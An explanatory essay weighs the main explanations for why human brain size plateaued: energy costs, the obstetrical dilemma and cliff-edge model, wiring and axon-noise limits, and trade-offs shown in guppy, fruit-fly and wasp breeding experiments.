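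The case for cooking is weaker than the arithmetic makes it seem. The formula assumes that each species eats exactly what its body size requires, but nobody measured how much the animals ate. The formula was also fitted to the real feeding times of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans, so the match between its predictions and those times is not an independent test. Isler told National Geographic that the argument rests mainly on the gorilla, which eats many leaves and so has to feed for longer. Meat and fat might have provided enough energy without fire. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the intake formula comes from primates that live largely on plants, and reworks the model without assuming that intake per hour depends on body size.

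Even if the calculation is right, it explains why apes have smaller brains than we do, not why ours stopped growing. By the same formula, a 64-kilogram primate that ate raw food for ten hours a day could support 113 billion neurons, almost a third more than we have. Cooking would have raised that limit further. And if *Homo erectus* escaped the limit by cooking, something else must explain why brain size in Gingerich's series of skulls stayed level from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago.

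### The cost of a brain 10% larger

In an adult who uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, the brain uses about 300. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10% larger would need 30 more, or 1.3% of a daily intake of 2,400. The figure of 400 kilocalories for the whole brain gives an increase of 40, and the figure of 6 kilocalories per billion neurons gives 52, which is still only about 2% of intake. Those 52 kilocalories amount to between a third and a half of a banana, or 13 more minutes of eating in the raw-food calculation.

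Even a small increase in energy needs can stop brain growth if the benefit of a larger brain doesn't outweigh it. Otherwise, it is hard to see why so small an increase would stop growth in a lineage that had already added 400 kilocalories a day to its energy use. Nave and colleagues found that a brain 10% larger goes with about three more IQ points. If needing 1% or 2% less food helped a forager more than those three points, growth would have stopped. The small benefit would then explain the plateau as much as the energy needs do.

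Defenders of the energy view can reply that the brain's energy needs should be judged in early childhood rather than over an adult's average day. At age four or five, the brain uses about 43% of a child's energy, so a brain 10% larger would raise the child's needs by about 4%. Children are also at their leanest around this age, so they have little fat to draw on, and they depend on others for much of their food. If they make up the difference by growing more slowly, they reach adulthood later, and more of them die before having children.

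A newborn's brain takes more than a third of the baby's energy, all of which comes from the mother's milk. Judaš and colleagues write that she can meet this demand by eating richer food, spending more time feeding, or nursing for longer, which tends to delay the next birth. They consider the idea that the energy a mother can supply early in life limits brain size well supported in apes and humans. This supply may also help to determine when birth begins. They add that none of the main energy hypotheses holds for all groups of mammals.

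Famine makes all of these demands harder to meet. Even then, a well-nourished adult who needed an extra 40 kilocalories a day would use up only about half a kilogram of body fat in 100 days. The same need could be decisive for a lean child or a nursing mother. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel note that orangutans on Borneo, where food is poorer, have smaller braincases than those on Sumatra. This hints that scarcity can limit brain size, though two populations can differ for many reasons.

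The reply makes an energy limit plausible, but the evidence for it consists of measurements of energy use. To show that energy stopped human brains from evolving to be larger, researchers would need to know how much larger brains increased child deaths or reduced the number of children mothers had, and what benefits larger brains brought.

### When food is plentiful

In countries where food is plentiful, needing more energy is much less of a disadvantage. A child who needs 4% more energy can eat that much more. But the extra food does not make brains grow, because genes largely set their size. Mallott and colleagues give this as the reason their mice had equally large brains despite differences in metabolism. Severe hunger can keep a child's brain from reaching the size its genes allow, but once a child has enough to eat, more food has little effect on brain size.

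Plentiful food removes a disadvantage of larger brains but does not cause selection for them, and in most places it has lasted for too few generations to change inherited brain size. The lack of visible brain growth since food became plentiful is therefore not evidence against the energy view. Farming is not a clear test either, because populations grew along with harvests, so individuals did not necessarily have more to eat.

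The surplus may go into fat instead. Kuzawa and Blair suggest that children whose brains need less energy, or whose demand peaks earlier, start to put on fat sooner and are more likely to become obese. They acknowledge that almost no data exist on how much the brain's energy use differs between children. This lack of data also affects the evolutionary argument, since selection could act on the brain's energy use only if it differed between individuals.

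## The view that childbirth capped head size

Even if our ancestors could have fed larger brains, babies with larger heads might not have survived birth. A baby's head has to pass through a ring of bone formed by the mother's hip bones and her sacrum, the fused vertebrae at the base of the spine. If this ring could not widen, it may have stopped larger heads from evolving, however useful a larger brain would have been.

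In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named this conflict the obstetrical dilemma. Upright walking favours a compact pelvis, with the hip joints close to the spine, while a large-brained baby needs a wide birth canal. Washburn thought evolution had partly resolved the conflict by shifting birth to an earlier stage of development, leaving more of the brain's growth until afterwards. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) reports that human newborns have no more than 30% of adult brain mass, compared with 40% to 65% in the great apes. The fit is still so tight that the baby usually has to turn and bend its head during birth.

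But human babies are born after a longer pregnancy than chimpanzees, 38 to 40 weeks compared with about 32. Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, calculated that human pregnancy is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our size, and that a human newborn's brain is 47% larger than a gorilla's. The newborn's brain is small only compared with an adult human's. Grunstra and colleagues accept this but still defend the rest of the dilemma, the claim that the pelvis limits the size of the newborn's head.

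### Why the pelvis is not wider

The traditional explanation is that a wider pelvis would make walking less efficient. With each step, one leg carries the body while muscles at the side of the hip keep the trunk from tipping. If the hip joints were further apart, the body's weight should act on a longer lever, and these muscles would have to work harder.

Dunsworth and colleagues measured this lever in 15 men and women and found that its length was almost unrelated to the width of the pelvis, because small differences in how people move compensate for the width. Most earlier studies had also found that women use no more energy than men to walk and run, despite having wider pelves.

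Grunstra and colleagues reanalysed simulations of 23 women walking and found that wider hips did raise the energy these muscles used. The effect shrank to about a third of its size after they adjusted for weight, height and speed, but it remained statistically significant. They add that selection may have long ago removed the pelvic shapes worst suited to walking, so living women would show only a weak effect. That is plausible, but it makes the walking explanation hard to test.

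A better-supported reason is the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle and connective tissue that holds up the organs. A wider canal raises the risk of incontinence and of organs slipping out of place. Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, found support for this in fossils. They reconstructed the pelvis of a young Neanderthal woman from Spain and compared it with two other adult Neanderthal pelves and 112 modern ones. The parts that matter for birth were very similar in Neanderthal and modern women, but those that matter for walking differed. They also found that modern women's wider canals do not require hip joints that are further apart for their size, because smaller joints and slimmer bone make room.

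They conclude that the main conflict was between childbirth and the pelvic floor. This is tentative because the sample included only two Neanderthal women, and the similarity could partly reflect common ancestry. But even if the pelvic floor, rather than walking, favored a narrow birth canal, there would still be a conflict over the canal's width.

### The mother's energy and the timing of birth

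Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's energy supply, not her pelvis, determines when a baby is born. People can rarely use energy at more than 2 to 2.5 times their resting rate for long. In the data they used, pregnant women reached about twice their resting rate by the sixth month and then levelled off, while the needs of the fetus kept rising. By nine months, when labour began, those needs were about to push the mother beyond 2.1 times her resting rate.

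They also calculated how much wider the canal would have to be for a baby to be born with 40% of its adult brain size, as a chimpanzee is. Its brain would measure 640 cubic centimetres instead of the usual 350 to 400, and its head would be less than three centimetres wider. Pelves already vary by that much among living women. However, three centimetres is a large increase for a head now about nine centimetres across, and when they estimated the drawbacks of a wider pelvis, they considered only the energy used in walking.

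The energy data came from just 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, combined 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries and found three problems with the proposal:

- On average, the women's energy use rose steadily until the end of pregnancy, with no sign of a ceiling.
- In four of the studies, average energy use passed 2.1 times the resting rate at least several weeks before birth, yet these studies reported no premature births as a result.
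- For a fetus to push its mother past 2.1 at 40 weeks, it would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms. The average newborn in these studies weighed 3.35.

A ceiling of 1.8 would predict a normal birth weight, but average energy use rose above 1.8 in all 12 studies. The studies used different methods, and two lacked measurements from before pregnancy, but the proposed trigger for birth still looks unlikely. Mothers probably come closer to their energy limit while nursing than while pregnant, as *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* also argues. Energy could therefore limit the brain's growth after birth without determining when birth happens.

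### The cliff-edge model

Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues (2024), in *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation*, cite an estimate that 3% to 6% of labours worldwide are obstructed. Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues (2016), in *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans*, explain why selection has not widened the birth canal enough to eliminate obstructed births, even though they can kill mothers and babies. Larger newborns survive better and narrower canals support the pelvic floor better, so fitness rises slowly as the fit gets tighter, then drops sharply once the head no longer fits.

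In a simple version, *x* is the size of the baby's head relative to the mother's birth canal, measured in standard deviations, with 0 as the tightest fit that still allows birth. Fitness is 1 + *s*·*x* when *x* is 0 or less and zero when *x* is above 0, where *s* is the fitness gained from a fit one standard deviation tighter.

An individual does best exactly at the edge. But babies and mothers vary, so if the average were at the edge, half of all births would fail. The population does best with its average some distance *m* below the edge. If *x* follows a normal distribution, the best distance satisfies *φ*(*m*)/*Φ*(*m*) = *s*, where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at *m* and *Φ* is the share of births that succeed:

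| Advantage of a tighter fit, *s* | Best distance below the edge, *m* | Share of births obstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 2% | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.7 | 4.5% |

In the model, even a small advantage can keep a few births in every hundred obstructed. Such births don't prove the model right, since a badly positioned baby can also obstruct labour. Grunstra and colleagues, who include Mitteroecker, acknowledge that the argument rests on a model, not direct observation.

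In the model, head size is limited only relative to the birth canal, which can evolve too. If larger newborn brains had become more advantageous, selection would have favoured wider canals, and obstructed births would also have become more common. So childbirth selects against larger heads, but it doesn't set a maximum size.

### The effect of caesarean delivery

Caesareans save mothers and babies who would otherwise have died in obstructed births, so the model in *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* predicts that fetuses or pelves will evolve in response. If *s* is 5%, half of the variation in fit is inherited, and caesareans make every obstructed birth safe, the average fit would tighten by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. The share of babies too large for the canal would rise from 2.0% to about 2.6% in four generations.

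A later version of the model also predicted that the need for caesareans would run in families. According to the University of Vienna's *Risk of Caesarean section is heritable*, Mitteroecker and his coauthors found studies in which women born by caesarean were up to twice as likely to have one themselves. This agrees with the prediction, but families also share attitudes, incomes and hospitals. *'Everyone in my family has C-sections'* reports that caesareans account for more than one in five births worldwide and nearly one in three in the United States, far more than the estimated rate of obstructed labour. Grunstra (2026), in *Humans are not unique*, notes that doctors increasingly perform them for financial or legal reasons.

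Watson and colleagues (2026) compared the fit between baby and birth canal in Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 and French births from 2011 to 2013, about four generations later. The share of births at risk because of a tight fit rose from 0.05% to 14.6%. The Konrad Lorenz Institute, where two of the researchers work, described this in KLI's *New Publication* (2026) as strong empirical support for the cliff-edge model.

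The increase is far too large to be mainly evolutionary. If fit is normally distributed with the same spread in both periods, a rise from 0.05% to 14.6% requires the average to shift by about 2.2 standard deviations. In the calculation above, four generations of safe caesareans shift it by 0.11 standard deviations. Better nutrition probably explains part of the rest, because babies grow larger as soon as living conditions improve, while their mothers' pelves still reflect the poorer conditions the mothers grew up in.

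The French sample may also contain too many difficult births. Frémondière, who also worked on this study, had earlier described a group of Marseille women who gave birth in the same years. Doctors had sent them for pelvic scans because of a scarred uterus, a baby that had been lying bottom-first, or a suspected or previous mismatch in size between baby and pelvis. If Watson and colleagues used the same women, their figure is weak evidence about French births in general. Caesareans may be changing inherited head or pelvis size, but a comparison like this cannot show that they are.

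### Tight births in other animals

The belief that human birth is uniquely difficult comes in good part from a diagram based on measurements that Adolph Schultz made in the 1940s. The diagram showed a human newborn's head almost filling the birth canal, while the heads of other newborn apes had plenty of room. But Schultz measured every species as a doctor would measure a woman, from the pubic bone at the front to the top of the sacrum at the back. In other primates the sacrum sits higher, so this line runs at a slant and makes the canal look longer from front to back than it is.

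Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, remeasured the entrance to the canal in 130 females of 29 primate species:

1. They made a three-dimensional model of each pelvis from scans and marked points along the rim of the canal and down the front of the sacrum.
2. For each species, they found the point on the sacrum that most restricts the opening, and used it in place of the top of the sacrum.
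3. They flattened the resulting outline and fitted the largest possible ellipse inside it, to represent the space for the head.
4. They compared this ellipse with the size of newborn heads, positioned as they usually are at birth. Human babies tend to come out with the back of the head first, and many other primates come out face first.

In other primates, the entrance to the birth canal was on average 11% smaller than the old method suggested. Humans still had the tightest fit of any ape, because our babies have large heads and our canals are small for our body size. But the fit was tighter in squirrel monkeys, bushbabies and patas monkeys. In squirrel monkeys and cotton-top tamarins, the head was almost twice as large as the opening.

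A tight fit doesn't necessarily make birth difficult for these animals. During labour, a squirrel monkey's pelvic ligaments relax and its hip bones temporarily separate, which doubles the size of the entrance to the birth canal. Macaques also have a fairly tight fit, but researchers who monitored 281 Japanese macaques over 27 years could not link any deaths to birth. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues measured only the entrance, while another team measured lower down and found a similar fit in chimpanzees and humans. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues think their own method is more reliable, because the lower part of the canal can widen during birth.

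Grunstra reviewed records of births that went wrong instead of relying on measurements of fit. She found difficult births across the placental mammals, including wild ones, and several species had rates as high as ours or higher. Babies too large for the birth canal were especially common in species whose young are large and well developed at birth. Most of these species neither walk upright nor have unusually large brains. Selection for large offspring of any kind can cause difficult births, so difficult births alone are poor evidence that the human brain had reached a limit.

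### From newborn heads to adult brains

Most of the human brain's growth happens after birth, so a fixed limit on the size of newborn heads need not limit adult brains. Suppose an adult brain measures 1,350 cubic centimetres, of which 378 (28%) are present at birth. For the adult brain to become 10% larger with no change in the newborn, growth after birth would have to increase by 14%, and the share present at birth would fall to about 25%. If the newborn's brain were also 10% larger, its head would be only about 3% wider, or roughly three millimetres, because volume rises with the cube of width.

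The fossil record suggests that newborn heads could grow too. Frémondière and colleagues combined six reconstructions of *Australopithecus* pelves with fetal heads of three sizes, and used measurements of 131 modern mothers and babies to predict the outcome of each birth. In their main analysis, they predicted a normal birth only when the newborn's brain weighed 110 grams, about 25% to 28% of adult size. If so, babies were already born with a human-like share of their adult brain size before the brain began to expand greatly.

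The method probably exaggerates how hard these births were. For two reconstructions of the Lucy skeleton, it predicted that a newborn with a brain of only 110 grams would need a caesarean, but the species couldn't have survived if most births had been impossible without one. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* also places the human pattern of rapid brain growth after birth millions of years after upright walking began. If *Australopithecus* instead followed the pattern of other primates, its newborns' brains weighed up to about 180 grams.

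Newborn brains are now about twice as large as the higher estimate and more than three times as large as the lower one. Birth canals and ways of giving birth must have changed to allow this growth, long after our ancestors began to walk upright. Widening the birth canal further might have required larger women, who would need more food, or caused more damage to the pelvic floor. These drawbacks would make further growth less advantageous, but they do not show that it was impossible.

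Leaving more growth until after birth has disadvantages too. It adds to the energy needs of early childhood and may leave infants helpless for longer, so that other adults have to help care for them. But it may improve learning. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* reports that humans have the most brain growth after birth of any placental mammal. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* describes the argument that a brain developing outside the womb can adapt its circuits to the world it will live in.

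Even a firm limit on adult head size would not have stopped intelligence from rising through better wiring.

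## The view that larger brains of neurons bring diminishing returns

Even with plentiful food and an easy birth, a brain made of neurons might gain less from each addition than from the one before. The journalist Douglas Fox set out this argument in 2011 in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. There are four obvious ways to improve a brain, and each causes trouble elsewhere:

- More neurons need longer wires, which delay signals.
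- More connections take up space.
- Faster signals need thicker wires and more energy.
- Smaller neurons fire at random.

The wires are axons, thin fibres that carry electrical pulses from one neuron to others. Short axons run through the grey matter of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They lie among the cell bodies and the dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. Long axons run beneath the cortex and form the white matter. Many are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up the pulses.

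### More neurons and more connections

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of neurons. Hofman points out that if each of *U* units has its own fibre to every other, the network needs *U*(*U* − 1) fibres, so ten units need 90 and twenty need 380. Real brains have only a tiny fraction of the possible connections. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) puts the chance of a direct link at about one in a hundred for two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex, and one in a million for distant neurons. Even so, long-range axons fill 44% of the volume of the human cortex.

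The share of the brain taken up by wiring rises with size. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans, and Hofman's model predicts about half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. A simple calculation shows why wiring becomes such a problem. Suppose that a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape:

1. Its width grows by the cube root of 2, so its long-range axons become 26% longer.
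2. For signals to arrive as soon as before, they must travel 26% faster.
3. In an axon with myelin, speed rises in proportion to thickness. The axons must therefore be 26% thicker, which enlarges their cross-section by 59%.
4. The volume of an axon is its length times its cross-section, and 1.26 × 1.59 = 2. Each axon now takes up twice the space.

The white matter has doubled too, so it has room for as many long-range axons as before. If the number of neurons has also doubled, there are half as many long-range axons per neuron.

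This assumes that white matter keeps the same share of the brain, that all long-range axons have myelin, and that none of them may become slower. In axons without myelin, speed rises only with the square root of thickness, as *The brain timewise* explains, and the result is worse. If the brain accepts longer delays, it can fit in more axons:

| Brain of twice the volume | Thickness of axons | Volume of each axon | Number of long-range axons | Delay |
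|---|---|---|---|---|
| With myelin, same delay | +26% | × 2.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Without myelin, same delay | +59% | × 3.2 | −37% | unchanged |
| Same thickness | unchanged | × 1.26 | +59% | +26% |

Large brains combine these solutions. In all mammals, the fastest signals cross between the two halves of the brain in under 5 milliseconds, because a small fraction of the axons gets thicker as brains get larger. Most axons stay thin, and the slowest crossings in humans take about 300 milliseconds. *The brain timewise* adds that thickening every axon would make the brain far too large for birth. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* found that the axons joining the two halves are no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. Since human brains are about three times as large, a typical crossing should take about 40% longer.

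*Time is of the essence* (1994) estimated that a signal on an average myelinated fibre takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel between the human temporal lobes. A calculation that needs many such crossings would be very slow. The paper suggested that large brains therefore keep each demanding task within one hemisphere, though other researchers dispute that delays explain this specialisation. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that slow axons may also be useful in themselves, in which case this argument overstates the harm from delays.

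Scans show the sparser wiring that the calculation predicts. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (2021), Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues compared 14 primate species whose brain sizes varied up to 350-fold. They divided each cortex into 100 areas and traced the fibres between them. Larger brains had fewer long-range connections, and signals had to pass through more areas, but neighbouring areas formed tighter clusters.

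A brain could keep its neurons better connected by growing more wire, but this soon defeats its purpose. About 60% of grey matter already consists of axons and dendrites. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe an analysis in which this share gives the shortest local delays, because thicker wires would carry signals faster but push the neurons further apart. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculated that the largest group of neurons that can all reach one another within about a millisecond has roughly as many neurons as a single column of cortex. Extra wire also has more surface through which sodium leaks in, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* notes that pumping it out takes energy.

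However, saving on wiring may reduce intelligence. Scientific American reports that in a 2009 brain-scan study led by Martijn van den Heuvel, people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Another study that year, of 29 people, linked direct and fast communication between brain areas to better working memory.

### Faster and clearer signals

The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling the width of an axon doubles the energy it uses but makes its pulses only about 40% faster. The 40% figure fits axons without myelin. Myelin speeds up pulses and saves energy, but it takes up room. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008) found that, from shrews to whales, white matter shifts from compact, slow axons that use a lot of energy to large, fast ones that use little. So larger brains can save energy on long-distance signals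 if they have the space.

Neurons could also send more pulses. Laughlin and Sejnowski calculate that the cortex's energy supply allows about five pulses per neuron per second in rats but fewer than one in humans. Making each signal clearer takes more energy too. Neurons produce pulses through ion channels, which are protein pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. The ratio of signal to noise rises only with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling it takes four times as many channels and four times the energy.

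Spreading information over many unreliable neurons therefore uses less energy than sending it through a few precise ones. Laughlin and Sejnowski cite estimates that a brain uses energy most efficiently when only 1% to 16% of its neurons are active at once. Synapses also save energy by failing to pass on 50% to 90% of the pulses that reach them. These failures halve the energy use of grey matter, and they do not necessarily lose information, because each neuron has about 10,000 synapses.

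### Smaller neurons

Smaller neurons would shorten the wires and leave room for more cells, but they would also have fewer ion channels. Heat alone can make a channel open or close. In a thick axon, these random openings and closings average out over many channels. In a very thin one, a single channel that opens by accident can start a false pulse. Channels that were harder to open would be more reliable, but switching them would take more energy.

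Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, sent the same input repeatedly through simulated axons whose channels opened partly at random. In an axon 0.2 micrometres thick, about one false pulse appeared every second. The timing of real pulses also became less exact over two millimetres, as the standard deviation of their arrival times rose from 0.38 milliseconds to about 0.6. The information in each pulse fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) Axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable. In axons thinner than 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, false pulses became so frequent that communication broke down.

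The minimum thickness of axons comes closer to being a firm limit than anything else in the argument, and some axons have already reached it. Fibres that carry pain signals can be as thin as 0.1 micrometres. The short-range axons of the cortex average 0.3 micrometres, so most could still become thinner. At 0.1 micrometres, nine times as many would fit through the same cross-section, but their signals would be much noisier and would travel at only 58% of the speed, because speed varies with the square root of an axon's diameter.

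### The best size for a brain

If each addition helps less than the last, there may be a size beyond which a larger brain is worse. Hofman estimates this size from how the parts of primate brains grow. As brains get larger, the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share of the total. The space left for everything else, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem, grows until the whole brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and then shrinks. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, no space would be left for these other parts. Hofman treats 3,500 as the point of greatest processing power and places modern humans at about two thirds of that maximum. On his measure, a brain about two and a half times as large as ours would be only one and a half times as powerful.

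He also describes a 1995 model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues of the trade-off between the number of connections and the speed of signals. In the model, the best brain size is about twice our present volume, and our processing ability is 20% to 30% below the best possible. Doubling the brain would therefore increase processing ability by 25% to 43%.

The two models agree fairly well, but neither measures intelligence. Hofman's assumes that a brain loses power once the parts outside the cortex start to shrink, and both assume that the brain's basic design stays the same. Even if they are right, they don't explain why human brains stopped growing at around 1,500 cubic centimetres, less than half the best size in Hofman's model. Hofman concludes that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but a gain of 50% would be large.

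Diminishing returns explain the halt better when combined with other drawbacks of larger brains. If doubling the brain's size improves processing by only about a third but doubles the energy it needs, growth can stop long before the brain reaches the best size for processing.

### Primates, elephants and whales

The design of brains has changed before. In most mammals, species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so they gain fewer neurons than their brain size suggests. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that in primates, most neurons in the cortex are hardly any bigger in species with larger brains. An owl monkey's brain is about twice as heavy as a marmoset's and has about twice as many neurons, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. In rodents, doubling the brain's mass adds only 60% more neurons. At that rate, a rodent with our 86 billion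 neurons would have a brain weighing 45 kilograms, whereas ours weighs about 1.4.

Rodents' wiring also gets bulkier faster as the cortex gains neurons. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that white matter volume in rodents roughly quadruples when the number of cortical neurons doubles. This is partly because the axons thicken.

Elephants and whales can have much larger brains than ours, weighing up to 6 kilograms in elephants and 9.2 in sperm whales, according to Mahon. But elephant neurons are about six times as large as ours, and 97% of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. The biologist Gerhard Roth argues that the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of their signals predict a species' intelligence better than brain size does. On his account, elephants and whales are less intelligent than expected for their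 brain size because their neurons are further apart and their signals slower.

Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, write that humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, more than any other mammal. But counts for whales vary widely, and one for the long-finned pilot whale is more than twice as high. If that count is right, either the number of neurons matters less than Roth's rule implies or their speed matters more. Whether or not it is right, whales are poor evidence about a primate brain of the same weight, which would have far more neurons, packed much more closely.

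Other changes have reduced the energy each signal uses. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, calculated that a synapse in the primate cortex uses only about a fifth as much glucose as one in the visual cortex of a cat or rat. Szegedi and colleagues studied fast-firing neurons that restrain the activity of others and use a lot of energy. In humans, 60% to 80% of these cells have some myelin on their axons, compared with 25% to 40% in mice. The human cells also leak less charge and need a smaller input to fire. Szegedi and colleagues inferred the energy savings from these properties rather than measuring them. Still, a forecast based on rodent brains would have greatly underestimated what a 1.4-kilogram brain can do, and forecasts based on today's primates could be wrong in the same way.

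### Ten bits a second

It is also unclear how far intelligence depends on the amount of information a brain can carry. Laughlin and Sejnowski estimate that the axons of the human cortex could transmit about a trillion bits a second in total, but the actual rate is always lower because few neurons fire fast at the same time. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

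If people act on so little information, the capacity of their wiring is unlikely to be the limit, and more or faster axons might not help much. Critics object that the estimate counts only the choices that matter for the task. The typist also controls dozens of muscles, keeps her balance and moves her eyes, and counting all those adjustments would give a far higher figure.

A more serious problem for judging intelligence is that bits measure how many options a person chose among, not how good the choice was. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally likely moves conveys five bits, whether the move wins or loses the game. A far more intelligent mind could play better chess at the same bit rate, so a low rate doesn't show that human thought is near a limit.

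### Rising costs without a wall

Apart from the noise in the thinnest axons, everything in this argument is a drawback that grows with brain size, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Simon Laughlin, whose work supplies much of the evidence, told Scientific American that he doubts brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects that putting more resources into a brain becomes less and less worthwhile. Roth is more inclined to think that the design has matured, because the circuits for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals. But these animals differ enormously in intelligence, so the shared arrangement leaves a lot of room for improvement.

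People whose brains are the same size and made of the same kind of neurons also differ widely in ability. Given the weak correlation that Pietschnig and colleagues found, IQs among people with the same brain volume would have a standard deviation of 14.6 points, almost as large as in the whole population. About one in forty of them would score at least 29 points above the group's average.

Much of the difference in intelligence between people is inherited, so selection could have raised the average a long way without enlarging the brain. The physics of neurons can't explain why this didn't happen, unless brains that work better also have drawbacks, such as needing more wiring or energy.

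## The view that gains in intelligence harm other traits or are undone by mutation

A brain that works better might harm other traits, even if it is no larger. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that this is why people are not more intelligent. Researchers can improve an animal's memory in the laboratory with a small molecular change, such as adding more of one kind of receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Hills and Hertwig knew of no natural population with this change. They reasoned that if better memory had no drawbacks, it would already have evolved.

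But a trait can stay level for other reasons. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three reasons why most animals may learn only moderately well. Selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack useful gene variants, or the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. Hills and Hertwig's argument depends on the third, so they looked for the drawbacks.

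### Attention and memory

Prolonging attention can harm performance on the task itself. Suppose that a task yields a total reward of 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) after *t* seconds, and that switching to a new task takes 5 seconds. The reward per second is (1 − e^(−0.6*t*))/(*t* + 5), which is highest when a person switches after about 2.9 seconds. Switching after one second lowers it by 28%, and staying for ten seconds lowers it by 36%. A drug that prolongs attention should therefore help people who switch too soon and harm those who already switch at the right time.

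Stimulants sometimes help weak performers but not strong ones. Hills and Hertwig cite a 2005 study in which modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In a 2009 study, amphetamine helped weak performers on a word puzzle but made strong performers worse. Chance may explain part of these results, because people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next, even without a drug. Even if the effect is real, it shows that attention can last too long, not that a person can be too intelligent. A more intelligent person might be better at judging when to switch.

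Exceptional ability in one area can also come with weaknesses in others. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble remembering faces because every change of expression confused him. Hills and Hertwig also mention savants, who are brilliant at one skill and poor at others. Another of their examples, which links one population's average IQ to its inherited diseases, rests on a disputed hypothesis.

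These cases are unusual. In the general population, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off would produce. A trade-off could still exist, just as people with large houses tend to have expensive cars even though they can't spend the same money on both. To find out, researchers have to change one trait and see what happens to the rest.

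### Guppies, flies and wasps

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes the method. They began with three groups of 75 pairs and let each pair breed before killing the parents and weighing their brains. From each group they started two lines, one from the offspring of parents with the largest brains for their body length and one from the offspring of those with the smallest. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

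*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that large-brained females did better in a learning task, and defends this result against two critics who doubted that it showed better learning. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But among 96 females from the seventh generation, brain size did not predict how they learned when the rewarded choice kept changing.

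The large-brained female guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and they grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. However, *The quick are the dead* reports that large-brained guppies survived better when housed with predators, so whether a larger brain is an advantage may depend on where the fish live. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose the trade-off between brain and gut, was wary of extending the result to other species. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she asked for similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

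Slow growth and small guts may result from the energy a larger brain needs, which the energy view already covers. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning instead of brain size. They let flies choose between two foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the same foods without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which food had been bitter therefore left more descendants. Over many generations, the flies became better at learning and remembering.

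*The quick are the dead* reports that flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives, and that their larvae competed less well. Flies bred for better long-term memory coped less well with drying out. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, tested the reverse and found that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Since selecting for either learning or long life changed the other, the link between them is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment.

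The costs were much smaller in wasps. *What are the costs of learning?* found that wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as others, stored as much fat and produced as many eggs. But their learning gradually returned to its old level once selection stopped, which suggests a small cost that the study did not detect.

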